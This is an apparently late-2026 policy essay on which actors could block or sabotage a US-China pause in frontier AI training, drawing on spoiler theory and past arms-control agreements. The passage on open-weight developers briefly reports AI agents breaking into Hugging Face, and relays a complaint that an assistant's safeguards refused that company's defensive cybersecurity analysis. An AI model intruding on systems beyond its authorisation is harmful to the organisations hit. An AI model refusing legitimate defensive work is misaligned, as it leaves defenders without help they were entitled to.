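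In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter describe a related tactic, provocation, in which terrorists goad a government into a response that harms bystanders and turns moderates against the government. Democracies may be more vulnerable because voters cannot see careful measures such as infiltration, so leaders feel pressure to do something visible. Similarly, if one Chinese company broke a pause, an American president might expel every Chinese inspector when closing a single site would have been enough.

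### What changes for companies and agencies

Commercial and bureaucratic spoilers rarely use violence. *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?*, a dissertation by Michael Findley, defines spoiling to include nonviolent strategies and attempts to disrupt the decision to negotiate. A company can sue, lobby or move its work abroad. An agency can delay, or classify information that inspectors need. Most of this is legal, and some of it is how democracies are supposed to work, so these spoilers are much harder to identify than violent ones.

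The label "spoiler" can also do harm. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, notes that critics have found Stedman's definition narrow and pejorative. That matters more when an agreement's opponents are citizens and businesses acting within the law, because its drafters could dismiss every objection as sabotage.

Nobody has signed a reciprocal pause, so by Stedman's definition nobody could have spoiled one in 2026. The term is still useful for people who try to stop an agreement from forming, as long as the definition considers their methods. On this view, a spoiler believes that a pause threatens its interests and tries to prevent or wreck it through deception or by obstructing commitments that authorized people have already made. Someone who only votes against a pause or argues against it in public is not a spoiler.

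A pause would also lack a neutral custodian. In Stedman's cases, the United Nations oversaw agreements to which it was not a party. The United States and China would have to police a pause themselves, and each would have potential spoilers among its own companies. Stedman observes that a spoiler's foreign patrons are slow to admit what their client is doing. A government whose leading AI company had cheated would also be tempted to delay admitting it.

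Most companies would be greedy spoilers in Stedman's sense, because they respond to costs and profits. Fines and inspections should therefore work better on them than on a militia. But a few people, such as an executive who thinks superintelligence must arrive as soon as possible whatever the risk, may hold total aims. Stedman points out that replacing the leader can change a group when the leader is the problem, and a board can replace a chief executive far more easily than peacekeepers can remove a warlord.

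### Five kinds of difficult actor

Several other kinds of actor can stop or weaken a pause, and each calls for a different response.

| Actor | What it does | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Veto player | Withholds consent that the rules require | Change the terms or offer something in return |
| Cheating signatory | Breaks its own promise but wants others to keep theirs | Improve detection and raise the penalty |
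| Free rider | Benefits from others' restraint without joining them | Make membership more attractive |
| Honest critic | Argues openly that the agreement is a bad one | Answer the argument |
| Spoiler | Uses deception or obstruction to make the agreement fail | Reduce its chance of success or meet a limited demand |

A spoiler wants the agreement to fail, whereas a cheater usually wants it to survive, because the cheater gains most while its rivals keep to the pause. Stedman's inside spoilers are harder to tell apart from cheaters, since they also let an agreement continue until they are ready to overturn it.

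A senator who votes against a pause because his state would lose several data centres has a selfish motive, but he is openly using a power that the Constitution gives him. He is part of a collective veto player, the 34 senators who can block a treaty. If he lost the vote and then leaked inspectors' confidential findings so that Beijing would withdraw, he would be a spoiler. Voting to cut the inspectors' budget is a harder case, because the vote is lawful but would obstruct a commitment the Senate had already approved.

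A laboratory that never signs a pause agreement breaks no promise by continuing to train. If it trains while its competitors wait, it is a free rider, and it may end the pause unintentionally, because the others will not wait indefinitely. It becomes a spoiler if it trains in order to make them give up the pause. Outsiders could rarely prove that intention, but they might not need to, since cutting off the laboratory's chip supply would work whatever its motive.

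Campaigners who reject pacing because they want a ban are honest critics. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

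These campaigners could still help defeat a weaker agreement. Suppose 70 senators want some limit on AI training, but eight of them refuse anything short of a ban. A treaty to pace development would then get 62 votes, five fewer than the 67 it needs if everyone votes. The eight would prefer the treaty to no limit at all, so they would have reason to vote no only if they expected it to make a ban less likely.

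Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so approving models one at a time could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, says that Amodei's proposals would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Both objections are to pacing. A reciprocal halt would be much closer to what Sanders and Casar want, and their bill includes a temporary pause, so their supporters might support one.

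### Interests and instruments in 2026

Several groups have reasons to resist a pause, and each could do so lawfully or through sabotage. The last column below describes hypothetical conduct.

| Actor | What it could lose | Lawful resistance | What would be sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Economic growth and the lead over China | Refuse to sign, or withdraw | Sign while approving a secret training run |
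| Sceptical developer | Customers, or its chance to catch up | Stay out, lobby or sue | Move a forbidden run to a hidden partner |
| Chipmaker | Sales | Lobby against the cap | Leave chips out of its sales records |
| Shareholders | Returns | Sell, vote or sue | Press managers to hide a violation |
| Open-weight developer | Freedom to publish its models | Ask for an exemption | Publish a forbidden model so that nobody can withdraw it |
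| Lobbying group | Its members' profits | Campaign and draft bills | Invent evidence that a rival is cheating |
| Security agency | Secret capabilities | Ask for an exemption | Hide a project from its own government's inspectors |

### The president

When President Trump announced the White House accord in September, he said the United States could not slow down because it might fall behind China and other countries, Israel National News reports. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and preferred it to more regulation. Earlier that month, he had rejected calls for stronger guardrails, saying the industry was already regulated enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

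Trump can block a treaty most effectively by doing nothing, since none can proceed without him. He can also promote voluntary commitments as a substitute for binding ones, which makes a law seem less urgent. Both tactics are lawful, and he has stated his position openly, so the evidence shows that he is a veto player. The best argument for his position is that if the United States slowed down alone, it would give up a lead it could later use in bargaining. That argument would not apply to a pause that China had joined and inspectors could check, and Trump has since spoken of "joint guardrails" with Xi.

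### David Sacks's case against regulated pacing

The most developed criticism from Trump's circle comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers. In May 2025 he called loss of control and widespread unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic article on a partisan site. But he thought Anthropic was exaggerating these dangers, and by October 2025 he was accusing it of regulatory capture, which means using rules to shut out competitors.

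In August 2026, he attacked a plan for an organisation like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, to test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. The delay he feared could be serious if only American developers had to wait. If each of Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day waits stopped all their progress, they would lose a seven-month lead over Chinese developers during the third or fourth wait. The real loss would be smaller, because they could keep working with their previous model.

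Sacks was friendlier to a voluntary slowdown. When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, he told them to "go ahead", since their companies were the frontier. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his view that the companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers prefer predictable models. He wrote that demanding regulation as a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe has also chosen product liability, with strict rules that start on 9 December.

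Liability has the advantage of making a careless company pay without requiring an official to predict which model is dangerous. It works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue after human extinction. If a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 billion.

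Sacks's advice also would not stop rivals from overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic if those two slowed down alone. Amodei favours regulation because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", but within a week subscribers had sued four of them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

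Sacks also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. He may be right, although the Chinese government has neither accepted nor rejected a reciprocal slowdown. If American officials repeat the prediction often enough, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States will never make a serious offer, and prepare to race. Still, none of this amounts to sabotage. Sacks has argued openly and has urged the leading companies to do part of what a pause would require.

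### Developers sceptical of a slowdown

Few leading developers openly defend racing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed Anthropic's approach and called for "deliberate pacing", according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, although the article's headline places him alongside Trump against Anthropic's call. His reservation was that a handful of companies should not control AI. Altman also supports pacing but says it does not mean stopping. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta gets closer to the frontier.

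Wang's remark suggests that a company may resist a pause even if it cares about safety. A company that is still catching up would see a freeze at today's capabilities as making its rivals' lead permanent. If it believes it can align its models as it goes, it will prefer a condition tied to its own safety work over a common stopping date. It can insist on that condition by staying out, since a pause among companies needs every frontier developer to join. Negotiators could meet this objection by letting companies that are behind train up to a common ceiling.

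Other opponents doubt the leaders' motives. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the September proposals self-serving because "competition is coming up fast". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's November proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, which is not the same as organised resistance.

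### Chipmakers and shareholders

Chipmakers would lose sales if a pause reduced demand for training, although their customers also buy chips to run finished models. After Amodei's September essay, Wall Street expected AI infrastructure construction to continue largely unchanged, according to Asianet Newsable. Investors apparently did not think pacing would cost the chipmakers much. A low cap like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cost them more.

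Chipmakers' main leverage is their control of the hardware and sales records that inspectors would need. In August 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed putting kill switches and hidden access into its chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. The objection is reasonable, because a switch that could stop every data centre would be an extremely attractive target, but it does not apply to sharing sales records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also signed the White House accord, but the accord limits nobody's purchases, so his signature does not show how he would react to a cap.

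Shareholders became more important in the autumn as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. If a delay reduced the company's value, they could sell, replace directors or sue. The directors have some protection because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets them weigh its mission against returns. A slowdown would save investors billions of dollars in training costs but give rivals a chance to catch up.

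Investors may even prefer a slowdown. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. A fund that owned shares in every developer would gain if they all spent less, but an investor with shares in only one would gain most if that company kept training while the others stopped. These are only incentives, and it is too early to say how the shareholders of a listed laboratory would vote.

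### Open-weight developers and the charge of a cartel

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Many of these developers compete on openness and low cost, and a pause might prohibit them from publishing stronger models. Publishing weights is also their most powerful way to undermine a pause, because it can't be reversed.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the case on their behalf. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards restrict cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. A rule that restricted powerful models to a few companies could therefore weaken defenders as well as attackers. This is a good argument for letting people keep existing open models, but a weaker one for publishing frontier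 models, because attackers can download them too.

The article also argues that pacing would create a cartel. It compares Amodei's proposals with the railways' campaign for published rates, which ended the secret discounts that had kept prices down. Once every company could see its rivals' rates, no cartel member could secretly undercut the others. The problem is real because verification that makes a pause stable could also stabilize price fixing, so inspectors should report on training runs but not on prices or customers.

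Another charge is that the evaluators are not independent. According to The American Conservative, METR receives part of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. These connections do not show that anyone has altered a finding, but they would give a rival laboratory or a Chinese official reason to ask for an evaluator that Anthropic had neither chosen nor paid.

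The American Conservative mentions the old observation that bootleggers and Baptists both wanted to ban alcohol sales, the bootleggers for profit and the Baptists on principle. Both motives can also be present on either side of the debate over a pause. Anthropic might gain commercially from a limit that would also prevent a disaster, and its opponents might profit from a race that they sincerely believe is safe. These possible gains are a reason to examine the terms of a pause, but they do not settle whether it is wise.

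### Lobbying groups

A company can praise a law's purpose while its lobbyists weaken the law, and Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, accuses Anthropic of doing this. According to Common Dreams, he said in November that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill, an industry draft from October. The draft would override certain state AI laws and prevent the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

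Bullock rejects the explanation that Anthropic backed the bill by mistake, and he predicts that it will keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make passing his five proposals one of his top priorities, with states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Congress could easily test who is right by writing a bill based on Amodei's essay and seeing whether Anthropic's lobbyists support it. If they worked against it in private while he praised it in public, Anthropic would fit the description of a spoiler, but one earlier bill is not enough evidence that it is one.

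Other lobbyists openly oppose strict rules. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light national regulation. Its best argument is that 50 different state laws would burden small companies more than large ones. That argument supports a single national law, which could be strict or lenient. Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, which is compatible with wanting national limits but not state ones.

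### Security agencies and Chinese actors

A security agency might want to keep training models for code-breaking or cyberattacks while civilian developers stopped. It would rely mainly on secrecy, and could ask for an exemption, keep inspectors out of classified sites or run a project known to only a few officials. Nobody outside government can say whether an agency in either country has a secret frontier training programme. An agency would have difficulty hiding a large site from satellites, but it could easily hide 1,000 chips.

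The agencies make a serious argument that a country that stopped studying offensive AI might not recognise a rival's breakout and would have to defend its networks against models it had never seen. Governments could allow supervised testing of existing models without exempting new training runs. A hidden project would likely do more damage than an openly negotiated exemption, because if the other country discovered it, it would probably conclude that the government had lied.

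China has counterparts to most of these actors, but outsiders know much less about their views. DeepSeek and the makers of GLM and Kimi publish their models' weights and use low prices to challenge the American companies, so a limit on publishing weights would hurt them badly. Local officials want investment, and the security services have reason to resist foreign inspectors. None of this shows that any of them has worked against a pause, and Chinese companies might welcome one if it came with access to chips.

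### Staff as a counterweight

The people who build the models can push for restraint instead. By the end of July, more than a thousand had asked for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race could threaten humanity by the end of the decade, and some of his colleagues publicly supported him. Resignations attract attention, but a company can replace one researcher, and the most worried people lose their influence when they leave.

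Researchers also have some power when they choose an employer. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an executive's own account, and he has a reason to give it, but competition for researchers could plausibly spread practices that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to persuade a company to stop training.

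*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a stronger form of pressure, in which each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier laboratory made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal names seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

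The organisers would begin with a survey to find out whether any version of the promise was acceptable. They would then build a secure website that checked where people worked but kept their names confidential until every laboratory reached *N*. Until then, the site would publish the number of pledges at each laboratory without naming the laboratory.

This design avoids the deadlock of circular promises because the pledges take effect together, so nobody has to act first. Signing also requires little of a researcher until enough others have signed, so the totals might show more support for a pause than anyone expected.

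One laboratory can prevent the pledge from taking effect. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would do so would be 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise it to 33%, but American researchers might then refuse to sign. Staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek could face government scrutiny and punishments worse than losing a job. Many researchers in the United States are on H-1B visas and would have 60 days to find another sponsor if they lost their jobs.

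The website is also vulnerable to spoilers. According to the proposal, there is probably no way to confirm a work email address without some risk of alerting the employer. A company that obtained the list could dismiss the organisers before the pledge took effect, and someone with access to several work accounts could add false names to trigger it too early.

By early December 2026 the pledge was still a proposal, and its author said they could not lead it. One reader estimated that the less cautious laboratories were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walkout would also need researchers at xAI to join. The pledge may also become less effective, because a strike by researchers will slow a company less as its models take over more of the research.

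## How agreements are undone from within and what makes them last

Evidence about how a pause in AI training might end has to come from older agreements. The United States abandoned three that limited dangerous technology: the 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has survived, partly because companies that had opposed the limits came to support them.

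### North Korea and the price of fuel oil

Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down its small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two much larger reactors. International inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. Both governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

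Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Stephen Bosworth, who ran the international consortium set up to build the reactors, later called the agreement a "political orphan". In an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, he said that conservatives saw the deal as giving in to blackmail and that the Clinton administration was unwilling to spend much political capital defending it.

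The opponents mainly targeted the funding, because the oil needed new money every year. *Breach of Contract in Korea* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 1998) reports that in October 1998 the House of Representatives left the $35 million for oil out of its bill. The Senate included the money but required the president to certify, among other things, that North Korea was not supplying missiles to states that sponsored terrorism. North Korea had fired a missile over Japan that August, but the Agreed Framework had never covered missiles.

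Congress usually paid in the end. Its funding rose from $22 million for 1996 to $95 million for 2002, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing for Congress (Niksch, 2003). Legislators refused part of the request only for 2000, and President Clinton found most of the missing money elsewhere. Opponents therefore made the agreement slow and uncertain without ending it. The consortium's completion date for the reactors slipped from 2003 to 2007, and builders laid the foundations only in August 2002.

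Bosworth thought the North Koreans minded the lack of progress towards normal relations much more than late oil deliveries. Accounts differ on whose fault that lack of progress was. Hecker and Serbin count the missing liaison offices among the American failures (*North Korea Hinge Points*, 2021), but Pollack writes that North Korea repeatedly blocked a regular American diplomatic presence in Pyongyang (*The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, 2003).

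Meanwhile, North Korea was cheating by running a secret programme, begun with Pakistani help, to enrich uranium, which offered a second route to a bomb. Clinton's officials reportedly learned of it in 1998 or 1999 and kept the agreement going. In October 2002 an envoy from President George W. Bush confronted the North Koreans, and the next month the consortium cancelled further oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

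Pollack concludes that the two governments no longer saw a compelling reason to keep the agreement, and that the discovery let both treat their promises as void. Some American officials had wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the State Department, wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". Jeffrey Lewis, who quotes him in The National Interest's *North Korean Nuclear Diplomacy Worked* (2015), suspects that a Democratic administration might also have let it collapse.

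The strength of the intelligence is also in dispute. American officials were admitting some doubt about it by 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An undone deal*, but Bolton insisted in the Washington Examiner's *Bolton* (2007) that it was solid. When Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited Yongbyon in 2010, his hosts showed him a modern enrichment plant. The programme was clearly real by then, but he could not tell from the visit how advanced it had been in 2002.

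North Korea's cheating and American opposition both contributed to the collapse. The cheating required a response, but the one Washington chose also released North Korea from the plutonium freeze. In 2007 Bush accepted a new freeze. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea pact marks major shift for Bush* quotes Senator Joe Biden calling it "virtually the same deal."

### The ABM Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, later reduced to one. The treaty lasted 30 years. It resembles a pause because, as Finke notes, it limited future technology as well as existing weapons, and each side gave up a possible advantage over the other.

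The Soviet Union seriously violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American intelligence spotted the radar in 1983. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout the dispute.

Many Republicans had wanted a national missile defence since President Reagan proposed one in 1983. In 1999, after a North Korean missile had flown over Japan, large majorities in Congress made it national policy to deploy one as soon as the technology allowed. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. He needed nobody's consent, and a court dismissed a lawsuit by members of the House who said he did.

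Bush justified leaving the treaty by saying that it stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, not by accusing Russia of cheating. Pollack writes that the Bush administration had North Korea in mind more than any other country. Domestic opposition therefore explains the treaty's end much better than Russian conduct does, but a country outside the treaty gave its opponents their best argument. A pause between the United States and China could end the same way if a third country began to catch up.

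### The Iran deal

In 2015 Iran accepted inspections and temporary limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty. Months before it was complete, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and opposed the deal, but their attempt to force a Senate vote on rejecting it won 58 votes, two short of the 60 they needed.

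President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Twice in 2016, Iran had slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, which some reactors use, and had corrected this by shipping the excess abroad. Trump objected to the deal's terms much more than to violations of them. His main complaints were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

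Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before openly exceeding the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to weapons grade. Iran is the clearest of the three cases because an opposition party took the American presidency and ended an agreement that Iran was largely keeping.

### How the ozone treaty won over producers

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1980 it helped set up an industry group that fought limits on them. By 1986 DuPont and the group supported an international limit. They expected the US government to regulate CFCs anyway, and a treaty would also apply to their European competitors. DuPont could also make substitutes, but these were more expensive and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. In March 1988, after scientists reported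 new evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

The treaty also gave countries reasons to join and stay. Members may not trade the restricted chemicals with non-members, and since 1990 richer members have paid for developing countries to convert their factories. Any member may leave with a year's notice, but none has.

AI developers have less reason to change sides than DuPont had. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's sales, and the substitutes did the same job. Frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a pause would deny them products they expect to be far more valuable than their current ones. They would save on training and could keep selling existing models without fear that a rival would release a better one, which might make a short pause tolerable.

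| Agreement | In effect | Opponents' main instruments | What the other party had done | What best explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework | 1994–2002 | Annual funding, then ending the oil shipments | Secretly worked on enrichment | Both cheating and domestic opposition |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | A 1999 law, then withdrawal | Built a forbidden radar, later dismantled | Domestic opposition, helped by a third country's missiles |
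| Iran deal | 2016–2018 for the US | A change of president, then withdrawal | Slightly exceeded one limit, then corrected it | Domestic opposition |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Lobbying before the treaty | Some members produced CFCs illegally | Substitutes, trade rules and payments |

### Why a pause might be doomed

A pessimist could argue from these failures that no pause in AI would last:

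1. A pause imposes losses on powerful actors.
2. Some of those actors can undo it.
3. At least one of them will.
4. Therefore the pause cannot last.

Wilkinson and colleagues make a related structural argument, that the main players' interests are too misaligned for better summits and clearer principles to fix the problem. Their argument is about why agreements fail to form, and they expect a crisis to "weaken vetoes" for a time, but the vetoes may recover. The Agreed Framework followed a crisis in which the Clinton administration had reportedly planned an air attack on Yongbyon, yet by the end of the year the agreement's opponents controlled Congress.

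The first premise is true at the start of a pause, but the Montreal Protocol shows that losses can shrink or turn into gains. People can also oppose an agreement without losing anything material. By October 1998, the United States had spent only about $134 million on the Agreed Framework, according to Cirincione and Wolfsthal, and South Korea had agreed to pay 70% of the cost of the reactors. The most determined American opponents objected to the principle of the deal, so no payment would have satisfied them.

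Whether those actors can undo a pause depends on its legal form. The president alone could withdraw the United States from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, so opponents needed only to win a presidential election. Opponents of the Montreal Protocol would also have to overturn a 1990 US law that wrote the phase-out of CFCs into the Clean Air Act. Actors who can delay an agreement may not be able to end it. Congress, for example, underfunded the oil deliveries to North Korea but did not stop them.

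The third premise becomes more plausible as the number of capable opponents grows. If ten actors could each end a pause alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in any year, the pause would have a 0.6% chance of lasting ten years. With three such actors, it would have a 46% chance of lasting five years. If each of the three had a 1% annual chance of ending it instead, its chance of lasting five years would rise to 86%. These probabilities are invented, and real actors may not be independent, since one election can change several actors' intentions at once. But the example illustrates why designers should try to reduce both the number of people who can end a pause alone and their reasons for doing so.

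"Last" is also ambiguous, because an agreement that eventually fails may still hold long enough to be useful. The Agreed Framework failed after eight years, but that is longer than most proposed pauses, and Bosworth estimated that its freeze had prevented North Korea from producing enough plutonium for almost 100 weapons. The pessimistic argument establishes a serious risk that a pause will end early, but not its much stronger conclusion. Four well-known cases, three of them chosen because they failed, are not enough to estimate that risk.

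### Statutes, payments and expiry dates

*Statutory backing* guards against a later president who wants to leave the agreement and legislators who withhold money. Congress could write the training limits into law, so that no president could cancel them alone, and fund inspections for several years at once. It could also restrict withdrawal, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the Senate. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a restriction.

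A statute, however, needs a majority at the outset. Clinton would have struggled to get one for the Agreed Framework after November 1994, and if he had needed one, there might have been no freeze. Even with a statute, an unwilling administration may enforce the limits weakly.

*Compensation* is for companies and regions that would accept a pause if somebody covered their losses. Stedman would call them limited spoilers. An H100 chip cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so a million idle chips with a five-year working life would lose about $6 billion in value each year. Two large governments could afford to cover that, but the developers' lost profits could be much greater.

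Compensation can also reward the conduct it is meant to end. Under the Kyoto Protocol, some chemical factories were paid for destroying a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. They earned so much that they appear to have made more refrigerant so they could destroy more of the gas. Similarly, if governments paid for idle chips, companies could buy more chips before the pause began. Governments could avoid this by paying only for chips that a company owned before negotiations started. Compensation also does little to sway opponents whose aims allow no compromise or who object on principle.

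*Short renewable terms* are meant for legislators and governments that might accept a pause but fear being trapped in it. A senator who would reject a ten-year pause might vote for a two-year one, and an unhappy signatory might wait for the term to expire instead of walking out. But opponents get another chance to end the pause at every renewal. If each renewal had an 85% chance of success, a pause that needed five of them would have a 44% chance of surviving them all.

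Annual funding gave the Agreed Framework some of the same weakness, even though it had no expiry date. Governments can reduce the danger by choosing terms that do not end just after an election and by negotiating each extension a year before it is needed. The United States and Russia extended New START just days before it was due to expire in February 2021. The treaty allowed only one extension and has since expired.

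### Answers to a suspected breach

*Proportionate responses* guard against officials who want to use a small breach to end the whole agreement. They also help a government that has broken its promise involuntarily. In 2002 Washington had several ways to punish North Korea without giving up the freeze on plutonium. Lewis asks why Washington should have responded to a different kind of cheating by freeing the North Koreans from their plutonium obligations.

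The members of the Montreal Protocol handled a breach better. In 1995 Russia said its factories could not stop making CFCs by the year-end deadline. The other members treated this as an inability to comply, restricted Russian exports, and agreed a timetable. Foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and production ended in 2000.

Under an AI agreement, a first small breach might lead to more inspections and the temporary closure of the data centre involved. A second might give the other country the right to carry out a training run of the same size. Suspending the limits would be the last step. However, a cheater could plan a series of breaches, each too small to end the agreement. Adding the breaches together would help, because ten forbidden runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would then bring the same penalty as one run of 10²⁵.

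*Joint bodies that examine allegations* guard against people who exaggerate or invent violations and governments that stall when accused. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ni. The two governments had no standing procedure for checking, so they had to negotiate access. The talks began in November and ended the following March, according to the joint statement in the Acronym Institute's *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site* (1999).

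Fourteen Americans visited the Geumchang-ri site in May 1999. According to the official account in the Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they measured and filmed the tunnels for two days and found mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that North Korea had not violated the agreement there. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea had first demanded $300 million for access and later received food aid worth about that much. Washington denied paying compensation.

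The inspection probably saved the agreement for a time, but it did not persuade everyone. Before it took place, a senior Republican staffer told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that it would "undoubtedly" show nothing and that the larger question was whether North Korea had a weapons programme somewhere else. His concern was justified, because the enrichment work was under way. Even when a joint body settles an allegation about one site, it cannot prove that there are no others.

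The Iran deal improved on this by setting a deadline. If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a joint commission could decide the dispute by majority vote, without an Iranian veto, and the whole process could take no more than 24 days. Washington and Beijing would both find it hard to accept losing a veto in an AI agreement, because the majority could order either of them to open a laboratory to its main rival. Fast access also helps anyone who makes false allegations to steal secrets, so the body deciding disputes would have to require some evidence before ordering a visit.

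### Limits that outlast a government

*Technical limits* guard against a future leader who wants to break out despite laws or promises. The Agreed Framework contained both a strong and a weak example. Yongbyon's small reactor was idle but intact, and the used fuel, which held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, stayed in the country. In January 2003, Niksch estimated that turning that fuel into four to six bombs would take five or six months.

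North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, even after the 1994 agreement collapsed. Hecker and Serbin estimate that they would have produced about 276 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with about 6 from the small reactor. Hecker estimates that North Korea still accumulated enough material for about 45 weapons by 2020, much of it by enriching uranium. The agreement left a lasting limit on large-scale plutonium production, which had worried negotiators most, but not on enrichment.

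Engineers in Iran filled the core of one reactor with concrete, and the reactor was still not operating years after the American withdrawal. They stored most of the dismantled centrifuges, which was much easier to reverse.

Unplugging AI chips resembles mothballing a reactor, since their owner could restart them within days. Removing the fast cables between the chips would cause a longer delay, and destroying the chips a much longer one. Not building a chip factory could delay a future government by years. Finke also describes proposals in which each signatory would hold digital keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt it by withholding them. A state could then stop a breakout directly instead of just responding to it.

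However, physical limits also bind a government that has good reasons to resume training. A country that had destroyed its chips could not easily respond to an outsider, and one that had given its rival a key would have to trust that rival not to switch off its data centres during a war. Physical limits also cannot remove what researchers have learned.

### Easy to join or hard to leave

All six remedies involve the same trade-off. A government is more willing to sign an agreement it can leave, but such an agreement gives its partners less security. Suppose two governments are considering a five-year pause, and each has a 30% chance of changing its mind, perhaps after an election. Each values a completed pause at 10 if it still wants one, and at −30 if it has changed its mind but cannot leave.

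If nobody can leave, the pause is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, to each government. Neither signs.

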